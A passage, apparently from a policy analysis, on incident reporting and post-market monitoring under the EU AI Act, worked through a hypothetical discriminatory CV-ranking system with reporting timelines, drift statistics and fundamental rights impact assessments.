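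The two passages are consistent if the loan example illustrates only the causal link and a provider must still check separately whether enough people were affected. The example does not include that check. AFME noticed the same conflict and asked for objective criteria for "large scale", comparable to the 5% threshold for property. It also asked whether the test applies to deployers.

An employer with 30 applicants a year may never see a large-scale pattern, even if its ranking system discriminates consistently. The provider might see one across 500 such employers, but only if each of them passes on its few cases. If small deployers apply the large-scale test to their own figures, many will conclude that they have nothing to report, and the provider will not be able to add their cases together. A more useful rule would count everyone affected by the same fault, whichever deployer they dealt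 with.

The test also sets a higher threshold for harm to rights than for bodily harm. One person's stay in hospital is enough to require a report, but one person's wrongful detention after a false face match would not be, because the harm, though grave, is not large in scale. The Commission's first stated aim for Article 73 is to give authorities an early warning of harmful patterns, which is difficult if providers report a pattern only once it has become large.

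The Commission could limit reports without setting a minimum number of victims. The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, which the Commission reproduces in a footnote, includes "a serious violation of human rights" without requiring many victims. Another footnote in the draft treats scale as one factor in judging seriousness. Under those footnotes, a provider would report a breach that is grave for one person or that affects many people, but not minor lapses. This would address most of the Commission's concern about too many reports and is closer to the Act's wording than the large-scale test.

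The published replies do not settle the matter, partly because the consultation form left little room for argument. Pandit (2025) published an expanded version of the answers from the AI Accountability Lab, a research group, as *AIAL's comments for Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions Draft Guidance* because the form had an "extremely short character limit". BSA (2025), which represents software companies, asked for a proportionate approach to what counts as serious and closer alignment with existing EU rules. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) described broad industry criticism of vague or undefined terms in the Act's definition.

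Civil liberties campaigners instead prioritised enforcement of the existing Article 73 requirements, which Liberties' *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025) called for in a separate consultation on the Digital Omnibus in October 2025. This is compatible with industry's demand for clear thresholds, since an authority can more easily penalise a company for not reporting if the company could have known that it had to.

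### Harm from wrong or unexpected use

Under a second limit in the European Commission's draft, an incident would count only if the deployer was using the system for its intended purpose or in a reasonably foreseeable way outside it. The draft would exclude an incident due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users".

Foreseeable misuse is also wrong use, so the exclusion makes sense only if it is limited to use that is both wrong and unforeseeable. On that reading, the exclusion does not apply when an employer uses the CV-ranking system for senior jobs, because the software company could easily have foreseen this. It probably also does not apply when an employer leaves rejections unreviewed.

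Now suppose the employer runs its own employees' CVs through the system to decide whom to make redundant, and the system ranks employees from one ethnic group at the bottom. The software company could argue that nobody expected a tool for ranking job applicants to be used to choose whom to dismiss. If the company is right, the draft would not treat the harm as a serious incident, even though the employees would be harmed no less than the rejected applicants.

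The exclusion would also affect the deployer, because its duty to inform the provider and the authority uses the same term. The Act does not limit that duty to normal use, but under the draft an employer could decide that its use was too unusual to count. The employer would then have a reason not to report its own mistake, and the provider might never learn that customers use the system in this way.

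The Commission gives no reason for the limit. The most likely one is fairness to providers, who can design and test only for uses they can imagine. That is a good argument for limiting their liability for the harm, but a provider can report an incident without admitting liability. Reporting lets the authority and other customers know that something has gone wrong. The first report of an unexpected use is the most important one to require, because once a provider has heard about one case, it can hardly call the next one unexpected.

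EU medical device law covers more user errors. Its definition of an incident, which the Commission quotes for comparison, includes use errors caused by the device's ergonomic features. A similar rule for AI would cover a manager who ranks applicants for a senior post because the software's menu lists that vacancy. The final guidance could adopt such a rule without requiring providers to report every careless mistake.

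### Incidents that other laws already cover

Some incidents fall under several EU reporting laws. Article 73 reduces this overlap by limiting certain providers' reports to breaches of fundamental rights.

Medical devices are the simplest case. If an AI system in a device misses a tumour, the manufacturer reports the harm to health under medical device law. If the system breaches EU rules on equal treatment, Article 73 requires a report to the authority the country has chosen for this purpose.

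The same limit applies to providers of Annex III systems that are subject to equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. The European Commission names three:

- The Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires operators of essential services to report significant disruptions within 24 hours.
- The NIS2 Directive, on cybersecurity, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of the notification.
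- The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to report major technology incidents.

Rights breaches in these sectors would still be reportable under Article 73. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system that manages electricity shortages uses a stand-in for household income and systematically cuts power to poorer areas. In another, a model uses postcodes and rejects loan applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods.

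However, the draft is inconsistent about critical infrastructure. It first treats an irreversible disruption that an operator has reported under NIS2 as a serious incident under the AI Act too, if an AI system caused it. Later, it concludes that incidents with Annex III infrastructure systems are reportable under the AI Act only if they breach fundamental rights. If the later passage is right, the two-day deadline for infrastructure would rarely apply to the systems for which it seems most relevant.

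The later passage also goes further than Article 73, which exempts providers that are subject to equivalent reporting duties. The laws that impose such duties mainly bind the operators of infrastructure. If a software company sells a control system to a waterworks, the waterworks may have to report a disruption under NIS2 while the software company does not, yet the draft would exempt the software company too. The authority responsible for AI might then not learn of a fault that also affects other waterworks using the same software.

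For other products in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and toys, a manufacturer may have to report the same incident under both the AI Act and product law. The Commission has promised to explain this overlap later. The draft still lists machinery in this group, although machinery has since moved to Section B. The Cyber Resilience Act adds another overlap. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of digital products have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

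AFME wants companies to "report once". It would extend the exemption to fundamental rights incidents, arguing that data protection law already requires a report in such cases, and would send AI reports through any future EU reporting hub. A single hub would save companies work without losing information, but the wider exemption would lose some. Data protection law requires companies to report personal data breaches, which are security failures such as leaks or unauthorised access. A CV-ranking system that discriminates but keeps every CV secure has not caused such a breach, so the law would not require an equivalent report.

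In AFME's own example, a recruitment system runs on another company's general-purpose model. That company updates the model, and the system begins to exclude or mark down candidates from a particular group. AFME uses the case to point out the overlap with employment law, which may well prohibit the discrimination. But an authority cannot learn from a prohibition that a model update has just introduced the same bias into every product that uses the model.

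### Reports that go to the AI Office

The Digital Omnibus redirected some reports from national authorities to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI. Under the new Article 75(1a), the AI Office receives a provider's report if the same company or corporate group developed both the AI system and the general-purpose model it is built on. It also receives reports about AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines.

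For systems in the first group, this arrangement does not cover reports about AI in Annex I products, critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, or about certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities or financial institutions.

If the software company in the CV example built its ranking system on its own general-purpose model, it would report to the AI Office. If it licensed the model from an unrelated company, it would report to the national authority. The deadlines are the same in both cases.

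The national authority would still supervise the employer, unless the employer belongs to the same group as the provider. The employer would therefore tell that authority about an incident that the provider reports to the AI Office. The AI Office must promptly pass the provider's information to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If the provider's representative is in Ireland and the rejected applicants are in Spain, the Irish authority gets the information. The Spanish authority would depend on the employer's message, or on cooperation between the offices, to learn what happened.

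Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents with the models themselves. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, lists deadlines of two to fifteen days for the first report, updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Article 73 has no such schedule after the first report, although a similar one would suit it well.

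### A timeline for the CV-ranking system

Suppose the software company launches its CV-ranking system in January 2028, after the high-risk rules have started to apply. The system uses another company's general-purpose model. A German employer uses the system for junior office jobs, as the instructions describe. In March, one of its recruiters wonders why a well-qualified applicant ranked 64th out of 80. She enters the same CV under a name more common among the ethnic majority, and it comes 9th. She repeats the test with 19 other CVs and gets similar results.

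| Date in 2028 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 6 March | The employer confirms the pattern, stops using the rankings and saves the logs. |
| Tuesday 7 March | Within 24 hours, the employer informs the software company, then any importer or distributor and the German authority. The company is now aware of the incident. |
| Thursday 9 March | The company reproduces the fault on a copy of the system and immediately submits an incomplete first report. |
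| Monday 13 March | The company finds the same pattern among customers in Spain and Poland. |
| Wednesday 15 March | The company reports a possible widespread infringement to the authorities in all three countries. It tells them that it will replace the faulty version, saves a copy and installs the correction. |
| Thursday 16 March | The German authority must have taken appropriate measures by now, seven days after the company's first report. |
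| Wednesday 22 March | The general 15-day limit expires. |
| Wednesday 12 April | The company submits its complete report, with the cause, the number of affected applicants and the results of new tests. |

The company has to report on 9 March because it established a likely causal link that day. If it had failed to reproduce the fault, it could have kept looking for the cause, but it would still have had to send at least an incomplete report by 22 March. If it had not answered the employer within 24 hours, the employer would have taken over the duty to report, with a deadline of 21 March, 15 days after its own discovery on 6 March.

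The date of 15 March is less certain because it assumes that the two days run from the discovery of the problem in Spain and Poland. An authority might argue that the company should have checked its other customers as soon as the German employer wrote, since the same software was likely to produce the same rankings. It is also unclear whether fair treatment in hiring is a "collective interest". The European Commission defines this as an interest that a group of people share, which seems to fit, but its examples are environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions. A cautious company would meet the shorter deadline and let the authorities decide.

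The Commission lists rejection by ethnicity as an example of a large-scale rights breach, so this incident would be reportable even under the narrow reading. The answer would have been less clear if the recruiter had tested only the first CV, because she would have had one suspicious ranking and no evidence of scale. Under the draft, her employer could then have concluded that there was nothing to report, while the same fault continued to affect applicants in three countries.

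## The case for monitoring against the documented purpose

In the timeline for the CV-ranking system, one recruiter doubted a ranking and tried the same CV under another name. An organisation cannot plan for that kind of luck, so it has to decide in advance what to measure and what to compare the results with. The AI Act requires the provider to document the system's purpose, limits and performance before launch, and the organisation can use that record as the basis for comparison.

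On what can be called the product-safety view, a high-risk AI system is a product like a lift or an insulin pump. Its maker states what it is for and shows that it is acceptably safe for that use. Monitoring after launch checks whether the system is still used for that purpose and is still acceptably safe for it.

A written purpose gives everyone the same fixed standard. If the instructions require a recruiter to review every rejection, and the logs contain 300 rejected CVs that nobody opened, there is little room to dispute that the instructions were not followed, whereas people can disagree for years about whether a hiring process is fair. An inspector who has never met the employer or the software company can repeat the comparison and get the same answer.

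Monitoring against the documented purpose also settles who has to act. If a hiring tool performs worse than documented while the employer follows the instructions, the software company must correct it. If the employer uses a tool documented for junior jobs to rank senior candidates, the employer must stop. Without a documented purpose, each could blame the other for poor rankings.

Checking a system against its written purpose is especially useful where nobody can observe the right outcome. An employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, so it can rarely count wrong rejections. But it can count applications rejected without anyone reading them, even before anyone has proved that a particular applicant suffered harm.

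### A method from medical devices

The experts who write European standards support this view most clearly. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, has published *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft standard on quality management for AI providers. Its introduction describes the AI Act as regulating AI "through the product safety system" that the EU already uses for other goods. A draft standard on risk, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, likewise builds on "established principles of product-safety-focused risk management".

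Much of the method comes from medical device standards. The risk draft takes its "risk management file", the collected records of a provider's risk work, from ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management. CEN notes that device makers commonly follow ISO 13485 for quality management, and recommends that they add the AI requirements to their existing procedures.

The drafters adapted their definition of harm from a general guide on product safety, removing damage to property as a harm in its own right and adding interference with fundamental rights. They also state that an interference can occur without any resulting loss and without the person's knowledge. The product-safety view therefore includes rights in its definition of harm, but the definition gives providers no method for detecting an interference.

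Post-launch monitoring also draws on auditing. Larsen (2022), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, summarises a paper in which Jakob Mökander and colleagues interpret the original proposal for the AI Act as a plan for a Europe-wide auditing system. An assessment before launch establishes that the product meets the requirements, and monitoring afterwards checks that it still does. AI in medical devices and toys often already needed an outside assessment, whereas the proposal let many providers of stand-alone systems assess their own.

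The comparison with medical devices is limited because a blood test can reveal an insulin pump's wrong dose within hours, while no comparable test exists for a wrongly rejected applicant. Device makers can compare documented performance with what happens to patients. In hiring, much more depends on whether the employer follows the documented process.

### Turning a purpose statement into checks

"Ranking applicants for junior office jobs" is too short to monitor against. The software company's full documentation might also include these statements:

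- Only trained recruiters use the system.
- The accuracy figures hold for applicants with a similar mix of experience to those in the tests.
- A recruiter reviews every rejection, and nobody reviews more than 40 a day.
- For at least 90% of applicants, the system reaches the same result, shortlist or reject, as recruiters who have not seen the ranking.

Each part of the purpose then needs a signal in the logs or other records, a threshold, an owner and a response:

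| Part of the purpose | Signal | Threshold | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Account that requested each ranking | One untrained user | Employer's HR manager | Suspend the account until the user has had training |
| People affected | Vacancy linked to each ranking | One senior vacancy | Employer's HR manager | Discard the ranking and sort those CVs by hand |
| Inputs | Share of applicants in each experience band | Stability index above 0.1 | Software company's data analyst | Find the cause and retest if necessary |
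| Role in the decision | Share of rejected CVs opened before the rejection goes out | Below 100% | Employer's head of recruitment | Hold the unread rejections |
| Operating conditions | Reviews per recruiter per day | Above 40 | Employer's head of recruitment | Add reviewers or delay decisions |
| Promised performance | Quarterly sample of 200 CVs that recruiters judge without the ranking | Below 90% agreement | Software company's quality manager | Investigate, correct and inform customers |

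Most of these thresholds come from the documents. If the tool is only for junior jobs, using it for even one senior vacancy departs from its documented purpose, and nobody needs statistics to establish that. A strict threshold doesn't require a drastic response, since the HR manager can discard one ranking without suspending the whole system.

The owner should be someone who can carry out the response. The software company's analyst may notice that an employer is sending rejections without reading them, but only the employer can stop them. Splitting the table between the two companies also shows which figures they need to exchange.

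All this has to happen before launch, while the software company can still decide what the system logs.

### What Spain's AI agency proposes

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), provides a more detailed official model in a guide to post-market monitoring. It developed the guide in a pilot programme with companies and outside experts. The guide is not binding, and AESIA plans to update it to reflect the Digital Omnibus.

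AESIA distinguishes an indicator from mere data. A blood sugar reading of 115 mg/dL is data, and it becomes an indicator once the monitoring team knows the acceptable range, which the guide gives as 70 to 99, and what a reading outside it means for the patient. Similarly, "760 CVs opened" in a hiring system means little until someone knows how many the recruiters should have opened and what follows if they did not.

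The guide sorts its indicators into four groups:

| Group | Examples | An acceptable range in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Predictions per minute, response time, accuracy, changes in inputs | 85% to 100% accuracy |
| Infrastructure | Processor and memory use, uptime, temperature | 20% to 90% processor use |
| User actions | Logins, requests per user, inputs from each user | 100 to 1,000 logins a day |
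| Security | Failed logins, unauthorised changes to files | No unauthorised changes |

Software collects and stores these figures, and alerts supervisors when a figure falls outside its range. In one of AESIA's examples, an insulin pump that normally makes about 45 predictions a minute suddenly makes 3,640. The supervisors receive an alert, review the records and trace the problem to a single device.

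Automatic alerts suit sudden changes, but for slower ones AESIA recommends running periodic tests and keeping a history of the results. If accuracy falls from 99.8% to 99.6% and then to 99.2%, every result is well above a minimum of 98%, but the trend deserves attention. The monitoring plan should list each task with its aim, frequency, responsible person and method of recording the result. It should also cover incident reports, training and, if possible, an independent evaluation.

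AESIA's best advice for hiring is to use a control sample when nobody can observe whether a decision was correct. In its example, a system recommends employees for promotion, and the company cannot tell whether the system was right not to recommend someone. HR staff therefore assess a group of employees without the system, and the company compares the two sets of decisions. The 200 CVs in the table above serve the same purpose.

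The guide is weaker on the purpose itself, because none of the listed indicators compares the type of decision with the intended purpose or counts how often a person reviews an output. A provider that tracked only the indicators on these lists would know the temperature of its servers but not whether recruiters read the rejected CVs. However, AESIA calls most of the lists minimums and tells providers to choose indicators based on their own risk assessment. Tracking inputs by user could also reveal a manager who feeds in CVs from unusually experienced people.

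### Measuring a change in the applicants

Suppose the software company documented that it tested its system on a group in which 60% of applicants had less than two years' experience, 30% had two to five years and 10% had more than five. In the latest quarter, the employer's 2,200 applicants were split 40%, 35% and 25% in the same groups.

The population stability index (PSI) condenses such a change into one number. For each band, the analyst subtracts the documented share from the current share and multiplies the difference by the natural logarithm of the current share divided by the documented share. The index is the sum of the results:

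PSI = Σ (current − documented) × ln(current ÷ documented)

| Experience | Documented | Current | Difference | Logarithm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.405 | 0.081 |
| 2 to 5 years | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.154 | 0.008 |
| Over 5 years | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.916 | 0.137 |
| **PSI** | | | | | **0.226** |

The index would be zero if the mix had not changed. A band that shrinks adds to the total, as one that grows does, because the difference and the logarithm are both negative and their product is positive. The most experienced band contributes most here because it has grown to two and a half times its documented share, even though the least experienced band changed by more percentage points.

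Banks use the index to check whether today's borrowers still resemble the borrowers whose data they used to build a credit model. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index's name and customary thresholds to a 1994 work by Lewis on credit scoring. An index below 0.1 calls for no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean the bank has to rebuild the model. The applicant mix has an index of about 0.23, so it calls for investigation.

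Potgieter and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary, since Lewis didn't tie them to a particular size of change or to the sample size. Software makers also disagree on them. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, a guide for users of its statistics software, sets the threshold for a severe difference at 0.2, so the same 0.23 would count as severe there.

A small sample can look different by chance. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues with 50 people in ten equal bands, the index reached 0.25 about 24% of the time even though the population had not changed. With 200 people, this almost never happened.

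They also criticise the 0.25 threshold for missing moderate changes in large samples. With 500 people and a true index of 0.1, the threshold almost never triggered a rebuild. This criticism is less convincing, because a large sample gives an accurate estimate of the index, and 0.1 is below 0.25. If a change of that size matters, the threshold is too high at any sample size.

Chance is not a plausible explanation for an index of 0.23 among the employer's 2,200 applicants. By the usual statistical approximation, random variation alone would push the index above about 0.003 in only 5% of quarters. For an employer with 30 applicants, that threshold is about 0.2, so the same index would be weak evidence of any real change.

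The index also depends on the choice of bands. If the company merged the two more experienced bands, the index would fall from 0.23 to 0.16 for the same applicants. The provider should therefore fix the bands in its monitoring plan before it sees the results.

Potgieter and colleagues propose deciding in advance how large a change is tolerable, such as five percentage points in any band, and then calculating a threshold that accounts for the sample size. This is easier to explain to a manager than an index of 0.1, but it doesn't explain why five points should be tolerable and ten should not.

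The software company can answer that from its own tests. Suppose the system agreed with recruiters on 94% of the least experienced applicants, 90% of the middle group and 78% of the most experienced. With the documented mix of applicants, those rates give an average of 91.2%, above the promised 90%. With the current mix, the same rates give 88.6%, so the system no longer performs as promised for this employer even though it has not changed.

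The quarterly sample of 200 CVs could easily miss that fall, because its margin of error is about four percentage points. The experience figures cover all 2,200 applicants and give a much clearer signal. They also take almost no extra work to collect, since the system has to read the CVs anyway.

The analyst can't tell from an index of 0.23 why the applicants have changed, so she would next break the figures down by vacancy. If the more experienced people are applying for senior jobs, the employer is using the system outside its documented purpose and has to stop. If they are applying for junior jobs because a large local firm has closed, the employer has done nothing wrong. The software company then has to improve the rankings for these applicants or tell customers that the promised accuracy does not hold for them.

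### When recruiters skip the review

Now suppose the employer rejected 2,000 of the 2,200 applicants, and the logs show that recruiters opened 760 (38%) of the rejected CVs before the rejections went out. The documentation requires recruiters to review all 2,000, but 1,240 people were rejected without a recruiter opening their CV.

An accuracy figure would not show whether the employer's own staff review rejected CVs. The system could agree with expert recruiters on 91% of applicants, exactly as in its tests, even if staff opened no rejected CVs, because the review determines how the employer uses the rankings, not how accurate they are.

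Skipping the review can make the system look more accurate. Suppose the company measures accuracy by how often the employer's final decision matches the system's recommendation, and recruiters disagree with 10% of the recommended rejections they actually read. If they read every CV, agreement would be 90%. If they read only 38% and accept the rest unread, agreement rises to about 96%, even though the system's recommendations are no better.

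AESIA similarly warns about metrics that improve although the system has not changed, and against retraining a system on decisions it influenced. If the software company trained its next version on this employer's decisions, the 1,240 unread rejections would count as evidence that the system had been right each time.

The employer's response should start with the reason for the low figure. Two thousand rejections a quarter come to about 31 per working day. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes more than two and a half hours a day, so it isn't surprising that busy recruiters skip some. The employer can give recruiters more time, hire help or stop using the rankings, but it cannot decide by itself that 38% is enough.

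The software company should check whether its other customers also skip the reviews. If only this employer does, a warning may be enough. If most do, the company has promised a safeguard that its product doesn't provide in practice, and it should change the design, for example by blocking a rejection until a recruiter has opened the CV.

Such a block would bring the figure to 100% without guaranteeing that recruiters read the CVs, since they could open each one for two seconds and close it again. The check can detect CVs that nobody opened, but not those that were opened without a proper review. To test the quality of the reviews, the employer could place a few strong fictional CVs among the rejections and count how many the recruiters reinstate.

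### Where the European standards stand

European standards are meant to give providers a common way to carry out such checks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, harmonised standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications, and the European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one benefits from a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities start by assuming the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

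The standard on quality management is finished. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July that it is the first standard in support of the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, it entered into force as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced its reference in the Official Journal five days later.

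This standard mainly concerns how a provider organises its work. The law firm CMS says the draft turns Article 17 into controls that organisations can implement and audit. The draft has separate clauses on monitoring after launch, serious incidents and changes to AI systems. An auditor could use them to check whether the software company has a monitoring procedure, who runs it and what records it keeps, but a company with an excellent procedure could still be tracking the wrong indicators.

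The risk management standard, which matters more for choosing the indicators, is still a draft. It entered public enquiry in May 2026, and iTeh Standards lists its publication date as 30 March 2027. If the drafters keep to that schedule, providers of hiring tools will have about eight months to apply it before the high-risk rules start.

The draft requires providers to analyse the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and to collect and review information after launch. It adds a useful note to the Act's definition of performance, under which providers should evaluate performance in the context where people use the system. This note supports checking the applicant mix as well as the model. The draft relies on a separate standard for logging and human oversight, and that standard was also unfinished when the enquiry began.

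The risk draft sets no acceptable level of risk, and providers must establish their own objective criteria. No general standard could sensibly set one level for lifts, loans and job applications, but this leaves each provider to choose many of the criteria used to judge its own product.

Critics also object to how the standards are written, and who writes them matters to anyone who wants to judge companies by them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained to the European Ombudsman about the transparency and inclusiveness of the process. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman asked the Commission for improvements in November 2026.

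### Providers set their own test

The main objection to the product-safety view is that providers write the documents against which everyone else judges their products. A provider that fears failing a precise standard can write a vague one. It might describe its system as "supporting recruitment" and require "appropriate human involvement". Almost any use would then match the documentation.

Defenders of the view can reply that a vague purpose makes the provider responsible for more uses. If the software company documents its purpose as "ranking job applicants", without limits, then ranking nurses, pilots and chief executives is all intended use. The company must analyse the risks of each use, test the system for it and state the accuracy customers can expect. If the system ranks pilots badly, the company has to correct the fault, because the customer followed the instructions. Under a narrower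 purpose that excluded pilots, using the system to rank them would have been the customer's mistake.

A broad purpose can also put a system in the high-risk category. According to Mondaq's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, the intended purpose determines the classification, and a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it.

The reply works well for a vague scope but less well for vague conditions. Suppose the instructions tell recruiters to review rejections "where appropriate". Nobody can derive a threshold from that, and an employer whose recruiters open 38% of rejected CVs could claim to be following them. The company that wrote the instructions may have to defend the wording under the Act's rules on human oversight, but only if an authority or a customer asks. One gap Mökander and colleagues found in the original proposal was that the public would not see how providers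 ensure compliance.

A provider can also protect itself by promising too much. It could require customers to fully review every rejection, knowing that hardly any of them have the staff to do so, and then blame them whenever something goes wrong. Monitoring makes this harder because the provider has to actively collect data and cannot ignore misuse that shows up in it.

Before buying, customers can identify vague documents by trying to fill in the table of checks using only the instructions and the sales contract. If the employer cannot find a threshold for human review, or cannot tell which applicants the accuracy figure covers, it should ask the software company for the missing information in writing. A large employer can insist on an answer, but a small one may have to choose another product.

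Precise documents do not cover risks that the provider never considered. The table of checks has no row for the career breaks in the earlier example, because nobody had thought of them when the company wrote down the purpose.

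## The case for monitoring effects on people's rights

The employer could have noticed the problem with career breaks by comparing how many women and men reached the shortlist, even if nobody had thought of career breaks in advance. This is the practical appeal of the rights-based view, which judges a high-risk AI system by what happens to the people it affects rather than by whether the system and its users match the documentation.

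An employer can use an AI system exactly as documented and still discriminate. Under the EU's equality directives, a neutral-looking practice counts as indirect discrimination if it puts people of a given sex, ethnic origin, age or religion at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The employer's intentions don't matter. A woman whom the system ranked low because of a career break has the same claim whether or not the recruiter followed the provider's instructions.

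Parts of the AI Act also depend on effects. A practitioner's blog post, AI Law Decoded's *"Intended Purpose" vs. "Effect" Under the EU AI Act*, notes that the ban on manipulative AI covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour. A harmless purpose in the technical documentation is therefore no defence. According to the post, many companies know how to document a system's purpose, but almost none can show how it affects people.

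### Why product-safety law fits rights poorly

Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, calls the EU AI Act "a product safety legislation at heart". Product rules specify in advance what a manufacturer must do, usually in quantities that are easy to measure. This suits a lift, because engineers can agree on how hard a closing door may press on a passenger. IACL-AIDC Blog's *The EU AI Act*, published by an association of constitutional lawyers, argues that rights work differently. What a right requires becomes clear only afterwards, when courts hear arguments about particular people in particular circumstances.

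The Act also lets a provider accept some remaining risk, an approach that Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes as "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". A lift company can reasonably accept a tiny chance of a bruised hand, since any passenger could be hurt and all of them benefit from the lift. But if a system that ranks job applicants still tends slightly to mark down one ethnic group, the same people bear the risk every time they apply.

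Grozdanovski and De Cooman add in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights* that the risks in the original proposal for the Act were threats to human rights, which are much harder to quantify than threats of physical harm. In *The AI Act*, Mantelero (2025) also sees a weakness in regulation based primarily on risk.

These arguments concern the design of the law, and nobody can test them against experience until the high-risk rules apply. The most cautious version comes from an article in the *Common Market Law Review*, also called *The EU AI Act*. It argues that combining product safety with fundamental rights can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two legal traditions, which leaves open the possibility that a better combination could work.

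### What FRA heard from the people who build and use AI

FRA's 2025 report is the best evidence on current practice. It draws on 38 semi-structured interviews with 11 providers, 10 deployers, 5 people whose organisations were both, and 12 experts. The interviewees worked on asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. FRA also gathered the views of 18 members of the public through short interviews or small focus groups.

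The sample is small, and FRA does not present it as representative. The findings on employment come from two providers, two deployers, three experts and six jobseekers. FRA also had trouble finding people willing to talk, even when it promised anonymity. Organisations with something to hide were presumably the least willing, so practice elsewhere could well be worse.

Without a structured way to assess risks to rights, the 26 providers and deployers handled them very differently. One deployer of an asylum system said it was an "unspoken premise" that the system did not compromise the rights to asylum and a fair trial. A provider of hiring software held quarterly meetings about the assumptions behind its test data, but never called this risk management. Another provider said that customers had shown too little interest in fundamental rights to justify internal guidelines.

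The most worrying example for anyone planning to monitor effects is a deployer of AI in employment that had measured bias by gender and age. Its staff became more aware of the problem, but the organisation introduced no new processes, measures or policies. As under the product-safety view, each measurement needs someone responsible for it and a planned response.

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) found more awareness of discrimination than in its 2020 research. But the people it interviewed relied heavily on human oversight as a safeguard, and there was little evidence of which safeguards work. FRA concludes that self-assessment is effective only alongside independent bodies with enough money and expertise. Article 77 of the EU AI Act gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights access to documentation they need for their work. In some cases, they can also ask the market surveillance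 authority to organise technical tests.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The Act's main instrument for considering effects on rights is the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. Four kinds of deployer must carry one out before they first use a high-risk system:

- bodies governed by public law
- private organisations that provide public services
- organisations that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud
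- organisations that use AI for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance

The duty covers Annex III systems, except those for critical infrastructure, but it does not cover the private employer in the CV example. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists employment management among several high-risk uses that raise comparable concerns about equity but do not require an assessment. A city council that bought the same software to fill the same junior office jobs would need to do an assessment. Legislators may have made this distinction because the EU Charter binds public authorities more directly than private companies, but applicants face the same risk from the ranking either way.

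According to FRA's summary of Article 27, the assessment must cover:

- the processes in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use the system
- the groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how human oversight will work
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise

The deployer can reuse an earlier assessment, or one by the provider, if it fits the case, and must notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Public authorities also add a summary to the EU database, which is public except for entries in areas such as law enforcement and migration.

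The deployer must update the assessment if it considers, during use, that any of the listed elements has changed or is out of date. Suppose the council predicted a low risk for applicants from ethnic minorities, and its figures later show that far fewer of them reach the shortlist. Its description of the risks is then out of date. But Article 27 does not require the council to collect those figures, and without them it may never find a reason to update the assessment.

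Several guides address this gap. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) recommends tracking errors, discriminatory outcomes and complaints during use, and updating the assessment after any material change. The civil society organisation ECNL worked with the Danish Institute for Human Rights to develop the model in its *Fundamental rights impact assessments*, which includes a separate phase for monitoring and review.

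The Digital Omnibus also changed how the rights assessment relates to the data protection impact assessment, which EU data protection law requires for high-risk uses of personal data. In the earlier wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, the rights assessment "shall complement" the data protection assessment. The amended text in the Official Journal of the European Union lets the deployer cross-refer to relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them into the rights assessment. This saves writing, but the deployer still has to assess everything the data protection assessment left out. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from Catalonia, combines both assessments in one 64-page document.

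The private employer will probably need a data protection assessment for its CV-ranking system. That assessment must consider risks to applicants' "rights and freedoms", so the employer could use it to plan checks on shortlisting as well as on data security.

The AI Office published a draft of the official template for the rights assessment on 16 November 2026, with input from FRA, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. It is taking comments until 15 January 2027 and looking for deployers to test the template on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, and an online tool will help them fill it in.

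Even a good template could produce poor assessments. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025) warns against reducing the assessment to a checklist. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, wants assessors to have expertise in fundamental rights and to involve the people affected. In the last step of FRA's own suggested method, the deployer assesses whether the interference with rights is necessary and proportionate, considering alternatives without AI. A deployer that does this honestly may decide not to use the system, which a comparison with the instructions could never lead it to do.

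### What a monitoring team can observe

Nobody can read a violation of a right off a dashboard, but problems with a right often leave traces that a deployer can look for. For the CV-ranking system, these might include:

| Right | What to observe | What the figures can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | Gaps between groups in shortlisting and in errors | People who gave up on the application form |
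| Effective remedy | Complaints, successful appeals and time to correction | People who do not know that software ranked them |
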